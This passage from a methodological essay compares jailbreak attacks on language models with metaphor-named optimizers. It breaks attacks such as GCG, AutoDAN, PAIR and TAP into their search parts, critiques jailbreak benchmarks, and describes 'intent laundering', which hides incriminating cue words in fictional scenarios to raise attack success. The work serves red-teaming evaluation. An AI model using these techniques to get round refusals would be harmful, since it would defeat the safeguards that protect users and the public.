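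Lones is more sympathetic. He doubts that the theorem's assumption fits the problems people solve in practice, but he sees some value in the argument because different optimizers do well on different problems. By that argument, an inventor would have to say which problems the new algorithm suits and why. Lones reports that researchers have made only limited progress on matching problems to optimizers, so practitioners usually have to try several, and each newly named algorithm adds another to try.

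## Whether jailbreak methods are old search under new names

The critics of the grey wolf optimizer restated its vocabulary in plain terms and compared its parts with those of older methods. The same exercise works on jailbreak attacks, where the parts to compare are what proposes new candidates, what scores them, which ones the attack keeps, and when it stops.

The table below does this for six families of attack, with a well-known example where the family has one. It draws mainly on the settings listed for the attacks run in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) and on the component lists in *EasyJailbreak*.

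| Family | What proposes candidates | What scores them | What the attack keeps | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search (GCG) | Small changes to a string of text, shortlisted with the model's gradients | The model's own output probabilities | The best-scoring string | After a set number of steps |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | Random changes to earlier prompts, and mixtures of them | A fitness value, from output probabilities or a judge | The best few prompts, plus new offspring | After a set number of rounds or at a preset score |
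| Iterative rewriting (PAIR, TAP) | A helper model that takes account of earlier attempts | A judge model | The history of attempts; in TAP, the best-scoring branches | At the first success or after a set number of rounds |
| Fixed templates (DeepInception) | A text that a person wrote in advance | Nothing until the final verdict | Nothing | After one response per template |
| Translation | A translation program, once per language | Nothing until the final verdict | The highest-scoring response | At the end of the list of languages |
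| Repeated sampling | The original request, unchanged | A judge | Any response that passes | At the first success or after K responses |

The biggest difference is whether one candidate's score affects the next proposal. It does in the first three families. A translation attack produces its fourth version the same way whatever happened to the first three, and templates and repeated sampling don't use earlier results either. These last three families therefore aren't metaheuristics, so it makes little sense to call them old metaheuristics under new names. They are closer to working through a list or drawing at random.

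Attacks also differ in kind when they need different access to the model. Gradient-guided search needs the model's internals, which an attacker who sees only finished text can't get by changing the search's settings. That attacker can still run the search on an open model and try the resulting text on a closed one. Against the closed model, that text is a fixed template, even though a long search produced it.

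Other differences are in a single component or its settings. When gradient-guided and genetic search use the same score, they differ mainly in how they propose candidates. Nguyen and colleagues ran two attacks that have different names but use almost the same loop of iterative rewriting. In one, the target itself rewrites the prompts and checks for refusals, with five starting points and up to five rounds each, for up to 25 target responses. In the other, PAIR, a second model rewrites the prompts and a third judges the results, with three streams of up to three rounds each, for up to nine target responses.

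### Is there a proof that two attacks are the same?

No one appears to have published a proof for jailbreak attacks like Weyland's for harmony search, or even a term-by-term analysis like that of the grey wolf optimizer. Researchers have proposed common frameworks for attacks, but that is a much weaker result.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the most general definition. They define a jailbreak method as a process that takes a model, a set of prompts and a judge, and returns a set of transformations $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K$. Each $\tau_k$ turns a harmful request $P$ into a prompt. Repeated sampling is the special case $\tau_k(P) = P$ for every $k$. Any method that builds prompts fits this definition, so fitting it doesn't show whether a method is original. Similarly, PSO and evolution strategies are both metaheuristics but different algorithms.

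Repeated sampling is a special case of a rewriting attack in which the helper model always returns the prompt unchanged. With the same number of responses, the best possible rewriting attack therefore does at least as well as repeated sampling, but an actual one can do worse because its helper may make the prompts less effective.

It would be hard to take the comparison much further, because the grey wolf rule is a formula that can be compared with another formula, while the corresponding step in PAIR is a language model following written instructions. Nobody can write down the distribution of prompts that the model produces. Two attacks might run the same loop but give this model different instructions and get very different results. A critic could show that the loop is old but would still have to test whether the instructions affect the results.

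*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red-teaming research, comes nearer to a component analysis. It describes automated attacks as "searchers" with three parts: a space of candidates, a goal and an operation that moves the search along. Its table sorts 20 methods this way, and PAIR and TAP get identical entries. But the survey's text explains that TAP explores a tree of alternatives and PAIR doesn't, so identical entries can just mean that the categories are coarse.

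*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes the text of an attack instead of the search that produced it. (A prompt injection plants instructions in a model's input to hijack its task.) The paper lists the functional parts that an attack text can have and treats two published attacks, ReNeLLM and HOUYI, as "projections" of a single row of that list, meaning that each has some of the row's parts. This claim of overlap is fairly specific, but it would remain true if one attack found its text by genetic search and the other by hand.

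### What the toolkits reveal

If attacks are mostly recombinations of known parts, it should be possible to rebuild them from a common kit. Several groups have done so.

*EasyJailbreak* describes 12 attacks using four kinds of component. A selector picks the candidates to continue from, a mutator changes them, a constraint discards those that are bound to fail, and an evaluator judges the responses. Four of the attacks (JailBroken, Cipher, DeepInception and MultiLingual) have no selector or constraint and share an evaluator, so within this toolkit they differ only in the mutator. TAP has a selector and a filter for off-topic prompts that PAIR lacks. These comparisons are evidence of overlap, but for the four attacks that differ only in the mutator, the mutator is more or less all that was new.

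In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks from the original papers and, where available, their code. They label each attack by its search strategy and by its "carrier", the way the prompt packages the request. By their labels, 16 attacks build a single prompt with no search loop, five draw independent variants, and three adapt from one attempt to the next without using the target model's responses. Only six use those responses to steer the search. The sample is incomplete, because Fang and colleagues chose papers that reported results on either of two popular test sets and left out attacks that need a model's internals. Still, it suggests that the typical jailbreak paper of 2023 to 2025 proposed a new way to word or encode a request, rather than a new search algorithm or an old one presented as new.

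The four search-strategy labels and five carrier labels make 20 combinations, but 12 of the 30 attacks fall into just two of them. Seven of the 12 are single prompts that disguise the request by encoding or masking it, although these include two pairs of variants from the same papers. The other five are feedback loops that wrap the request in a scenario. Eight combinations are empty, and an author could make a technically new attack by filling one, much as swapping one operator is enough to make a new optimizer. Lin and colleagues recommend their three-part scheme partly because it opens up a large space of such combinations.

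Fang and colleagues report that on average 82.5% of the code for an attack is reused. They count the same 2,014 lines of framework code toward every attack. DeepInception adds only 101 lines of its own, so its reused share is about 95%, while GTA adds 1,385 and has a reused share of about 59%. The shared code handles tasks like formatting messages, caching and logging, so even attacks with unrelated algorithms would share it. The 82.5% therefore measures how much engineering the framework saves and is weak evidence that the algorithms are alike.

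Their results suggest that, on average, an attack's carrier affects its success more than its search strategy does. They ran all 30 attacks on ten models, the newest being GPT-5.1, with the same test set and judge. Mean ASR ranged from 49.4% to 60.3% across search strategies and from 39.3% to 66.0% across carriers. This is only a hint, because some groups contain just three attacks and each attack kept its own default settings, including its number of tries.

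Settings that a paper barely mentions can matter even more. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the original code. Access to the code raised the mean ASR from 66.5% to 86.3%, and raised GTA's by 48.6 percentage points. They chose some of the five attacks because the rebuilt versions had gained the most over the published results, so the average is probably higher than it would be for other attacks. They found that the code mainly specified low-level choices and added no new mechanisms. Since two versions of the same attack can differ by almost 50 points, a gap that large between two differently named attacks may not be due to the ideas they are named for.

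The newest kit removes the need to write new code for each attack. In *Paper2Skill*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract each method into a standard record of its conditions of use, its ordered steps and what may vary. Fixed rules then turn the record into a reusable package. The team built 30 packages this way, but the current system sends messages prepared in advance, and they note that attacks that adapt to the target's responses need additional logic. The table also separates attacks that use feedback from those that don't.

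Wu and colleagues also compared six rebuilt methods with the published results. The mean ASR was 72.65%, against 72.86% in the original papers, but individual methods ranged from 34 points below their published rates to 37.5 points above them. Rebuilding a method in a common format can therefore remove or add something important.

### Fruit flies against language models

*Obscure but Effective* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, February 2026) presents a jailbreak attack that uses the fruit fly optimization algorithm, a metaphor-named algorithm with steps called "smell search" and "visual search". The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "bio-inspired search", and it appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

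Huang and colleagues compared their attack with six earlier ones on six models, using 50 goals from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Their attack reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on every model. The best earlier attack reached 88% on GPT-4o.

The design has some familiar problems. Huang and colleagues kept the earlier attacks in their original settings, so the budgets differed. They also measured success and efficiency in separate runs. Their search scores each candidate up to 120, and 80 or more counts as a success. In the success runs, the search continued until it reached 120 or ran out of rounds, but in the efficiency runs it stopped at 80. The 100% success rate on GPT-4o and the average of 1.28 queries per goal therefore come from different runs.

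TAP, one of the earlier attacks, also did surprisingly badly, with 12% on GPT-4o in this comparison. Its inventors had reported 94% on a model of that name with AdvBench goals, and Fang and colleagues got 86% when they rebuilt it. The judges differed, so the low score doesn't prove that Huang and colleagues ran TAP poorly, but a reader can't tell how much of the new attack's lead comes from the attack itself.

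In the most useful experiment, reported in an appendix, Huang and colleagues replaced the fruit fly algorithm with two other optimizers and tried each version on GPT-4o. The fruit fly version succeeded on all 50 goals, a genetic algorithm on 47 and plain random search on 45. Even random search did slightly better than the best earlier attack, which had succeeded on 44. On this model, most of the lead over earlier attacks seems to come from the set of candidates searched, and little from the fruit fly algorithm.

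The five-goal gap between random search and the fruit fly algorithm may not mean much either. If the two were equally good and their results differed on exactly five goals, all five would favor the same optimizer one time in 16. The gap is suggestive, but it's weak support for Huang and colleagues' claim that the algorithm is "the optimal choice".

They also report that the fruit fly version needed 1.28 queries per goal, against 6.10 for random search. This is hard to reconcile with their published pseudocode, in which the search evaluates a starting batch of five candidates before it first checks whether to stop. Every goal should therefore take at least five responses from the target. Perhaps the actual program stops earlier than the pseudocode. In that case, the 50 goals used 64 queries in total, only 14 more than the minimum of one each, so at most two goals can have needed more than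 the five starting candidates. The search draws those candidates at random before any fruit fly step, so the fruit fly steps would have had little chance to help.

The optimizer seems to have mattered more on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a harder target, where adding it raised the ASR from 60% to 100%. But that experiment compared the fruit fly search with no search, so it shows that searching helped but not whether another optimizer would have done as well.

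### The complaint about repetitive papers

Security researchers had already begun to complain about their own literature. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an April 2025 essay on the ICLR Blogposts site, argues that most jailbreak papers look the same and that the field has become "a new ImageNet competition". ImageNet is an image-recognition test on which researchers competed for years to make small improvements. The essay caricatures a new jailbreak paper as showing that X′ does 5% better than method X on models everyone already knows are vulnerable to X.

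The number of papers grew fast. Lin and colleagues counted two papers on red-teaming generative models in January 2023 and 57 in February 2024, although their count includes defenses, benchmarks and surveys. A later survey, *SoK* (2026), started with 271 candidate studies or methods related to attacks, found in searches up to August 2026, and ended with 116 distinct attacks. The survey also screened for relevance, so the difference of 155 isn't a count of duplicates. The number of names doesn't show how many ideas there are either. Lin and colleagues found several different algorithms called AutoDAN, whereas the usual problem with metaphor-named algorithms is that one idea has many names.

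Camacho-Villalón and colleagues asked whether the grey wolf optimizer's search was new, whereas the essay asks whether an attack exploits a new weakness. The essay argues that researchers should stop proposing new fictional scenarios or encodings, because everyone knows that both can work. By this standard, a crude attack that reveals an unknown weakness is worth publishing, while a brilliant new optimizer that exploits a known one adds little. This seems the better standard for security. It also suits the evidence from the toolkits, where many attacks use no search and so can't be judged on whether their search is new.

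It is hard to apply, though, because "encoding" is a broad label. Fang and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-5.1 that shared a carrier label, the one for disguising and reconstructing a request, and the attacks got 0% and 94%. They also differed in search strategy, so the encoding may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who knew only that encodings sometimes work would not have predicted both results.

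The essay also points out that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG attack rather than its slightly improved successors. The author takes this as a sign that the improvements didn't matter much. But researchers could equally be using the old attack out of habit, which is how critics of metaphor-named algorithms explain comparisons with outdated rivals.

Some colleagues replied to the author that even incremental work is valuable, because it brings people into the field and builds shared knowledge that may lead to something better. The author largely agrees and objects mainly that the effort could go to more valuable work. Others replied that researchers judge the impact of their own work poorly, so reviewers should help decide which papers are worthwhile.

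### What one successful attack proves

A stronger defense of unoriginal attacks is that they can still disprove a developer's claims about a model. If a developer says that a model refuses a certain kind of request and someone gets it to comply, the claim is false, whether the attacker used a new algorithm, an old one or a lucky guess.

Attacks that are unoriginal as search algorithms can still find a model's most serious weaknesses, as happened with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Half of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues ran on it never succeeded, and a tester who happened to pick those 15 might have called the model robust. The mean ASR was only about 9%, but the two most successful attacks worked on 82% and 51% of the goals. By Fang and colleagues' labels, the first just draws independent variants, and the second builds a single prompt with no search loop.

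An unoriginal optimizer usually can't make up for its lack of novelty in this way, because papers on new optimizers mostly report results on test functions whose minimum is already known. Getting close to zero on the sphere function teaches nobody anything about that function. But if an engineer uses the whale algorithm to find a lighter bridge that is still safe, the design is valuable even if the algorithm isn't new. Similarly, a successful attack on a model in use can reveal something that its developer didn't know.

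This defense holds only if someone checks that the response really is harmful, because a judge's mistake proves nothing about the target, and if the paper states which model and settings it attacked. The discovery is also worth less if the target's weakness was already public, which is the essay's point about X and X′. For example, another demonstration that GPT-4o can fail is still a valid proof, but it is useful to few people.

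Even when all this holds, the defense supports only the claim that a particular target can be broken, not that one attack is better than another. As Nguyen and colleagues note, a successful example doesn't establish how consistently an attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. An attack that succeeds once in 10,000 tries and one that succeeds every time both prove that the weakness exists, so ranking them requires comparable success rates. The defense also doesn't support the claim that one model is safer than another, because when an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may be the wrong one for it, as half of the 30 attacks were for GPT-OSS-120B.

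Many papers make both kinds of claim. Huang and colleagues showed that six models could be made to comply with harmful requests, and that finding doesn't depend on the fruit fly algorithm or on a fair comparison with TAP. Their claim to outperform earlier attacks and their case for the fruit fly algorithm do depend on that comparison.

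## Test sets that reward a shortcut

A comparison of two methods can mislead, even with the same problems, budget and judge, if the problems share a feature that helps one method but may be absent from real problems. Optimization researchers found this flaw in their most popular test functions. Many classic functions, including the sphere function, have their minimum at the origin. An algorithm that drifts toward zero on every problem will reach those minima quickly and score well, but it won't help an engineer whose best design has no reason to lie at zero.

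In *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026) separate two versions of this fault. An algorithm has a center bias if it tends to search near the middle of the allowed range regardless of the function. It has an origin bias if its formulas implicitly use the zero point, for instance by multiplying every position by a number below 1. The two biases look the same when each coordinate runs from −5 to 5, because the middle of that range is the origin. A test can tell them apart if the range is shifted to run from −2.5 to 7.5, which puts the middle at 2.5.

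### Why the grey wolf rule favors zero

The origin bias of the grey wolf optimizer follows from its update rule, which displaces the three best solutions (the leaders) at random and moves every solution to the average of the results. Suppose the search has already succeeded, so that a solution and all three leaders sit exactly at the optimum $X^*$. Ideally the solution would now stay there. But with $X^*$ in place of $h^k_t$ and $x^i_t$, the rule still displaces each leader by

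$$\alpha_t\,(2r^k_t - 1) \odot \left|2q^k_t - 1\right| \odot \left|X^*\right|.$$

Until $\alpha_t$ reaches zero at the end of the run, this is zero for every random draw only if $X^* = 0$. In one dimension with $\alpha_t = 1$, the new position typically misses $X^*$ by about 19% of $|X^*|$ (one standard deviation). A solution already at the optimum therefore typically moves about 10 away if the optimum is at 50, but never moves if the optimum is at zero.

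The formula also explains why the algorithm converges on zero so fast. Once the solutions cluster around a point, their step size is proportional to that point's distance from the origin. If the optimum is the origin, this distance is the remaining error, so the steps shrink at the right rate as the solutions approach the optimum. With a cluster at 0.01 and the optimum at 0, a typical step is about 0.002. With a cluster at 20.01 and the optimum at 20, the remaining error is the same but a typical step is almost 4, so nearly every move makes the solution much worse.

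There is a general condition for avoiding this problem. Many update rules have the form

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_k c_k\,(x_{a_k} - x_{b_k}),$$

where the first sum mixes positions with weights $w_i$ and the second adds multiples of differences between positions. Such a rule is translation invariant, meaning that it works the same way wherever the problem lies, if and only if the weights $w_i$ sum to 1. To see why, add the same vector $s$ to every position. The differences don't change, and the first sum grows by $s\sum_i w_i$. The new position should move by exactly $s$, so the weights have to sum to 1.

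The rule "multiply by 0.9" fails because its weight is 0.9, not 1. It moves 10 to 9, but if everything shifts by 100, it moves 110 to 99 instead of 109. Standard PSO passes because it gives the current position a weight of 1, and every other term in its update, including the velocity, is a difference between positions. The grey wolf rule fails because it multiplies a leader's position by $2q^k_t$ before subtracting the solution's position, so the result is almost never a true difference between positions.

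### The shift test

Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, tested for bias by moving the test functions and checking how the results changed. Deriving a bias from the formulas instead takes work, and the code may not match them. Kůdela told his employer, Brno University of Technology, that a well-functioning algorithm works the same way when the task moves away from zero.

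He took 13 classic functions in 30 dimensions. Eight have their optimum at the origin and four have it near there. He gave each method at most 50,000 evaluations per run and averaged its error over 20 runs. The error is the gap between the best value the method found and the true minimum. Then he shifted each function by 10% of its range in every coordinate and repeated the runs. The sphere function, for example, has a range of −100 to 100, so its optimum moved from 0 to −20 in each coordinate.

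A shift of this size hardly changes the difficulty, so the ratio of the shifted error to the unshifted error should be about 1. Kůdela calculated the geometric mean of the 13 ratios (the 13th root of their product) and took a mean above 10 to confirm a center bias. To avoid dividing by a number close to zero, he treated any error below $10^{-8}$ as $10^{-8}$.

The geometric mean keeps a single outlier from determining whether a method is flagged. The satin bowerbird optimizer's error grew almost 50,000-fold on one function but less than sevenfold on each of the others. Its mean was 3.95, so Kůdela didn't flag it. Differential evolution had a mean of 0.97. The thirteenth function served as a check. Its optimum is at about 421 in a range of −500 to 500, so a pull toward zero doesn't help. On that function, all five methods he reports in detail had ratios close to 1.

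Of the 90 methods he tested, published between 1987 and 2022, 47 were biased. The threshold of 10 is arbitrary, but 41 of the 47 had means above 100, so a stricter threshold would not change the count much. The earliest biased method dates from 2012, and most of the recent ones he tested were biased. The test has some noise or blind spots. One older method, the memetic algorithm, did about 600 times better after the shift, which a center bias can't explain.

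Lack of novelty and center bias are separate faults. The grey wolf optimizer had a mean ratio of about 889,000, and the whale algorithm, which reuses the grey wolf rule in two of its three moves, had a ratio of about 1,900. But harmony search, cuckoo search and the firefly, bat, moth-flame and antlion algorithms all had ratios below 2. Cat swarm optimization, which prompted Campelo and Aranha to start their catalog, also had a ratio below 2.

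Dropping the metaphor makes a method easier to examine, but it doesn't fix bad testing either. The abstract of the 2021 paper that introduced the Runge Kutta optimizer criticized metaphor-based "fancy" optimizers and their "biased verification methods on easy problems". The paper offered a "metaphor-free" method based on a standard technique for solving differential equations. That method's mean ratio was about 74,000. On one function, its average error was no more than $10^{-8}$ before the shift and about 30 after it. The arithmetic optimization algorithm, which also has a mathematical name, had the worst ratio of all 90 methods, at about 10 billion.

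The bias can lead to bad advice. *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets* (2026) compared optimizers for building design, including the Harris hawks algorithm. Harris hawks would have been the first choice based on the centered test functions in 30 dimensions. It came last on the same functions after they were shifted and rotated, and it finished in the lower half on three engineering problems.

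Shifting the functions is easy and was already a familiar fix. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) lists optima near the center among the typical sources of bias and points to newer test suites that move them.

### Optimizers written by language models

Some researchers now have language models write optimizers. The model proposes programs, and the system scores them on a set of training functions and keeps the best for the model to revise. Because the system selects programs by score alone, it could also keep one that gains points through a center bias.

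Xu and colleagues ran the shift test on 329 published optimizers written by language models and 330 designed by people. They changed Kůdela's settings somewhat, using 5 and 10 dimensions, 2,000 evaluations per dimension and 30 runs. In 5 dimensions, the test flagged 6 of the 312 model-written optimizers with valid results (1.9%) and 149 of 325 human-designed ones (45.8%). In 10 dimensions, the rates were 1.8% and 47.5%. Most of the flagged human designs had an origin bias, like the grey wolf optimizer.

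These figures don't show that language models are better at designing optimizers. Most of the model-written programs were the best results of long searches, and the benchmarks used in those searches mostly place the optimum away from the center, where a center bias would rarely help. The human designs were library versions with default settings. Xu and colleagues therefore say that the comparison applies only to these collections, not to human and model designs in general. They also tested where algorithms end up on a purely random function, and found a structural bias in 290 of 310 model-written optimizers, mostly toward the edges of the range.

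A controlled experiment tested whether the training functions matter. One language model evolved optimizers in 40 runs with identical instructions. In 20 runs, the 12 training functions had their optimum at or near the center. In the other 20, the optimum moved to a new random place each time a program ran. The shift test in 10 dimensions flagged 5 of the 20 final optimizers from centered training and none from shifted training.

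This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. If the location of the optimum made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, or about 9% after correcting for testing in both 5 and 10 dimensions. The evidence from 5 dimensions alone is weaker, at 3 of 20 against none of 19. Xu and colleagues also increased the runs per group from 5 to 20 after looking at the early results, which makes the usual significance levels less reliable.

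The runs suggest that the bias survives because centered training rarely replaces biased programs once they take the lead. A biased program became the best so far in six of the centered runs and three of the shifted ones, so the model wrote such programs under both kinds of training. In five of the six centered runs, the biased program remained the best until the end. In the shifted runs, unbiased programs replaced all three within a few generations.

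In one centered run, the cause was a bug that left some candidate solutions as rows of zeros, exactly on the optimum of most training functions. On a scale from 0 to 1 where faster progress scores higher, the program scored 0.80 on unshifted functions and 0.43 on shifted ones. After Xu and colleagues fixed the bug, it scored 0.44 on both. In another program, particles could move at most 5 units per step in a range from −5 to 5, so any particle that left the edge at full speed landed exactly on zero. Lowering the limit to 4.7 removed the bias.

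But a preference for the center can also be good design, because the middle is a sensible place to start when the optimum could be anywhere. One of the flagged programs was a version of CMA-ES, a modern evolution strategy that adapts the distribution it samples from, and it started its search in the middle of the range. When Xu and colleagues made it start at a random point instead, its score on shifted functions fell from 0.50 to 0.23. In the experiments in *A Deep Dive into Effects of Structural Bias on CMA-ES Performance* (2024), CMA-ES variants also did best with a central optimum, whatever kind of bias they had. Xu and colleagues therefore ask whether a piece of code still helps when the optimum moves, which seems the right question for attacks too.

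### Harmful goals that are harmless

The goals in a jailbreak test set can share features unrelated to how harmful they are, much as the test functions in an optimization benchmark can share an optimum at the center of the search space. The most basic fault is that some goals may not be harmful at all. An attack then gets credit for an answer that the target would, and should, have given anyway.

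Chouldechova and colleagues found this in the test set of a large comparison of jailbreak attacks by Chu and colleagues. The set has 160 goals, ten for each of 16 categories that model providers restrict. Without any attack, the success rate was 31% on Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that comparison, and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories it was between 80% and 94%. The adult content category includes requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these would not violate the providers' policies under any reasonable reading.

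The auditors compared each goal in the political category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly break the policy for only one of the ten goals. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of the goals are worded as questions about whether the model can do something, not as requests to do it. In one case Llama 3 answered that it could help and asked for details, apparently taking the question to be about marketing. The goals therefore don't support Chu and colleagues' conclusion that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition.

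A high success rate without an attack doesn't alone prove that the goals are harmless, because the target may be unsafe or the judge too generous. Someone has to read the goals to find out. On 50 goals from AdvBench, Nguyen and colleagues got 0% for unmodified requests on Llama 2 7B and 24% on Vicuna 7B, but they used a different judge, so the difference from 31% and 52% can't be attributed to the goals alone.

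Harmless goals in a test set can shrink the gap between two attacks or reverse their ranking. Suppose a set has 60 harmful goals and 40 harmless ones, and attack A succeeds on 30 of the harmful goals while attack B succeeds on 20. If the target answers all the harmless goals under both attacks, A wins by 70% to 60%, a smaller lead than its 50% to 33% on the harmful goals alone. But if A disguises its requests so heavily that the target misunderstands half of the harmless ones, A scores 50% and loses to B's 60%, even though it succeeds on more of the harmful goals.

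Developers also disagree about what is harmful. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out that even AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. They recommend restricting test sets to content that most or all developers consider harmful.

Safety benchmarks disagree more on some categories than on others. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ranked 13 models with several benchmarks, all of which take their categories from providers' policies. The rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. They matched categories by label and call this part of their analysis exploratory, but it suggests that two test sets with a "political" category may not measure the same thing.

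A test set can also mix several things under one score. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined how 81 models did on HarmBench, another popular set of harmful requests. Statistical models predicted held-out results much better when they gave each tested model three separate scores, for direct requests, requests inside a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, than when they gave it a single score for its tendency to refuse. About a quarter of the items concern copyright, so an attack that is good at extracting song lyrics could outrank one that is better at obtaining dangerous instructions. The ranking might change with the share of each kind of request.

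### The same request many times

AdvBench has about 520 harmful requests, but far fewer are distinct. According to *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), its creators wrote 50 of them by hand and generated ten more for each from a few examples, which probably explains much of the repetition.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured the repetition by turning each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Over 45% of AdvBench requests had a near-duplicate with a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means identical. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench requests were unique, compared with almost 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in its GSM8K sample. Keeping one request from each group of duplicates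 at a threshold of 0.9 reduced AdvBench to 207 requests.

Duplicates give some requests extra weight in the success rate. If the set contains 20 versions of one request and an attack works on that request, it may gain 20 successes from what is really one. Duplicates also make results look more precise than they are. With 520 independent goals and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 4 percentage points either way. If the goals carry only as much information as 207 independent ones, it is about 7 points.

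Researchers often use much smaller samples. Beyer and colleagues list papers that tested on 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, often with the selection documented poorly or not at all. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests that earlier researchers had chosen to avoid duplicates. This keeps near-identical requests from being counted more than once, but 50 requests are too few to distinguish two attacks unless their success rates differ widely. If an attack succeeds on 25 of the 50, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 36% to 64%.

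### Words that trigger a refusal

The wording of the goals may be the closest counterpart to an optimum at zero. Requests in AdvBench and HarmBench use openly incriminating language, such as "steal" or "without getting caught", far more often than Golchin and Wetter think real attackers would. They call these expressions triggering cues. If a target refuses mainly because of the cues, any attack that hides them, for instance by encoding or translating the request, will do well on these test sets. Its advantage might be much smaller on requests that never contained such words.

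There is good evidence that models react to words as well as to harm. The literature review in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) describes several benchmarks that have caught models refusing safe requests that merely sound dangerous. Beyer and colleagues cite one such request, about stabbing a balloon to make it pop. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained versions of a model on 256 harmful queries. In each version's training data, only the responses to queries containing one particular word, such as "drug" or "shoot", included an explicit refusal statement. Each version then complied less often with harmless queries that contained its word, while its behavior on other queries hardly changed.

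Golchin and Wetter make the much stronger claim that cues largely drive models' refusals. They had a language model rewrite each request to remove the cues while keeping the harmful intent, a procedure they call intent laundering. Across ten models, the mean ASR rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. On StrongREJECT, which they had not used in designing the procedure, it rose from 3.5% to 88.1%.

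These effects are large, but the rewriting changed two things at once. It replaced incriminating words with neutral ones, and it moved many requests into fictional scenarios, such as a game. Fictional scenarios are themselves a well-known jailbreak attack, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from removing the cues. Golchin and Wetter even present the same procedure, with repeated attempts, as a new jailbreak attack. One could therefore read the 87.5% as the ASR of a good attack rather than the models' true failure rate on ordinary requests.

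*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a much smaller effect when it sorted existing AdvBench requests by whether they contained trigger words. One model refused every request in both groups. Another refused 66% of the requests with trigger words and 59% of those without. It also refused 12% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. On this evidence, models respond mostly to harm and a little to wording.

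The two results are compatible. An AdvBench request without trigger words can still state its purpose openly, while intent laundering is meant to leave the purpose implied. Repeating the experiment with only the words changed, and again with only the setting changed, would show how much each contributes. Until someone does this, it seems safe to say that cue words affect refusals, but not that they explain most of them.

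Even a modest effect of wording can affect a comparison of attacks if it helps some attacks more than others. An encoding attack removes the visible cues from every request, while repeated sampling leaves them in. A test set full of cues could therefore give the encoding attack an advantage it would not have on more neutrally worded requests.

### A matching check for attack rankings

Kůdela's test moves the optimum, which shouldn't affect the results, and checks whether it does. Researchers could test jailbreak attacks the same way, by varying features of the goals that are irrelevant to harm and checking whether the ranking of the attacks holds.

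Researchers would first remove harmless goals and merge near-duplicates, since rewording can't fix those. For each remaining goal, they would write matched versions that ask for the same harmful thing in different ways, for example with openly incriminating words and with neutral ones, or as a question and as a command. Each pair should differ in only one feature, to avoid the problem with intent laundering. People who don't know the purpose of the study would confirm that answers to both versions would be equally harmful. The researchers would then run every attack on every version, with the same target, budget and judge.

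Adding harmless counterparts of the harmful requests would make a test set more useful. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) paired AdvBench requests with harmless ones of almost the same form, for example by replacing a request for dangerous instructions with one for a dessert recipe. If a target model refuses many of the harmless requests, it is reacting to their form, and an attack may be succeeding only because it changes that form.

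A comparison of attacks depends on their order and the gaps between them, not the overall level. If neutral wording raises every attack's ASR by 20 points, the ranking doesn't change. But suppose an encoding attack has an ASR of 70% to a scenario attack's 50% on openly worded goals, and 55% to the scenario attack's 60% on neutral ones. The results would then show only that the encoding attack works better on openly worded goals.

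Some changes in rank will be due to chance, especially between attacks with similar scores. One can correct for this by first measuring how well each ranking agrees with itself, for instance by computing it separately from two halves of the responses. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two versions and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two rankings, the corrected correlation is

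$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{R_1 R_2}}.$$

An observed correlation of 0.72 with reliabilities of 0.8 becomes 0.9 after correction for unreliability, so most of the apparent disagreement would be noise. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used this correction to compare how 91 attack templates ranked on different models. The corrected correlation was 0.74 between models trained with the same recipe and 0.71 between models trained with different ones. Since attacks rank differently even on similar models, a matching check has to keep the target model fixed. With only five or six attacks, a correlation is too coarse to be very useful, and it is better to check whether each claimed win holds in every version.

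Rewording requests is a less exact check than the shift test. Anyone can verify that moving the sphere function leaves its shape and minimum value unchanged, but rewording a request may make it vaguer or less harmful, and people comparing the versions may not notice. A changed ranking also doesn't show which version is the better test. If real attackers write openly incriminating requests, an attack that works best on those has a real advantage, much as starting in the middle helps an optimizer when the optimum could be anywhere. To decide which version is better, researchers would need to know how people who misuse models word their requests.

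## Budgets: how many tries each attack gets

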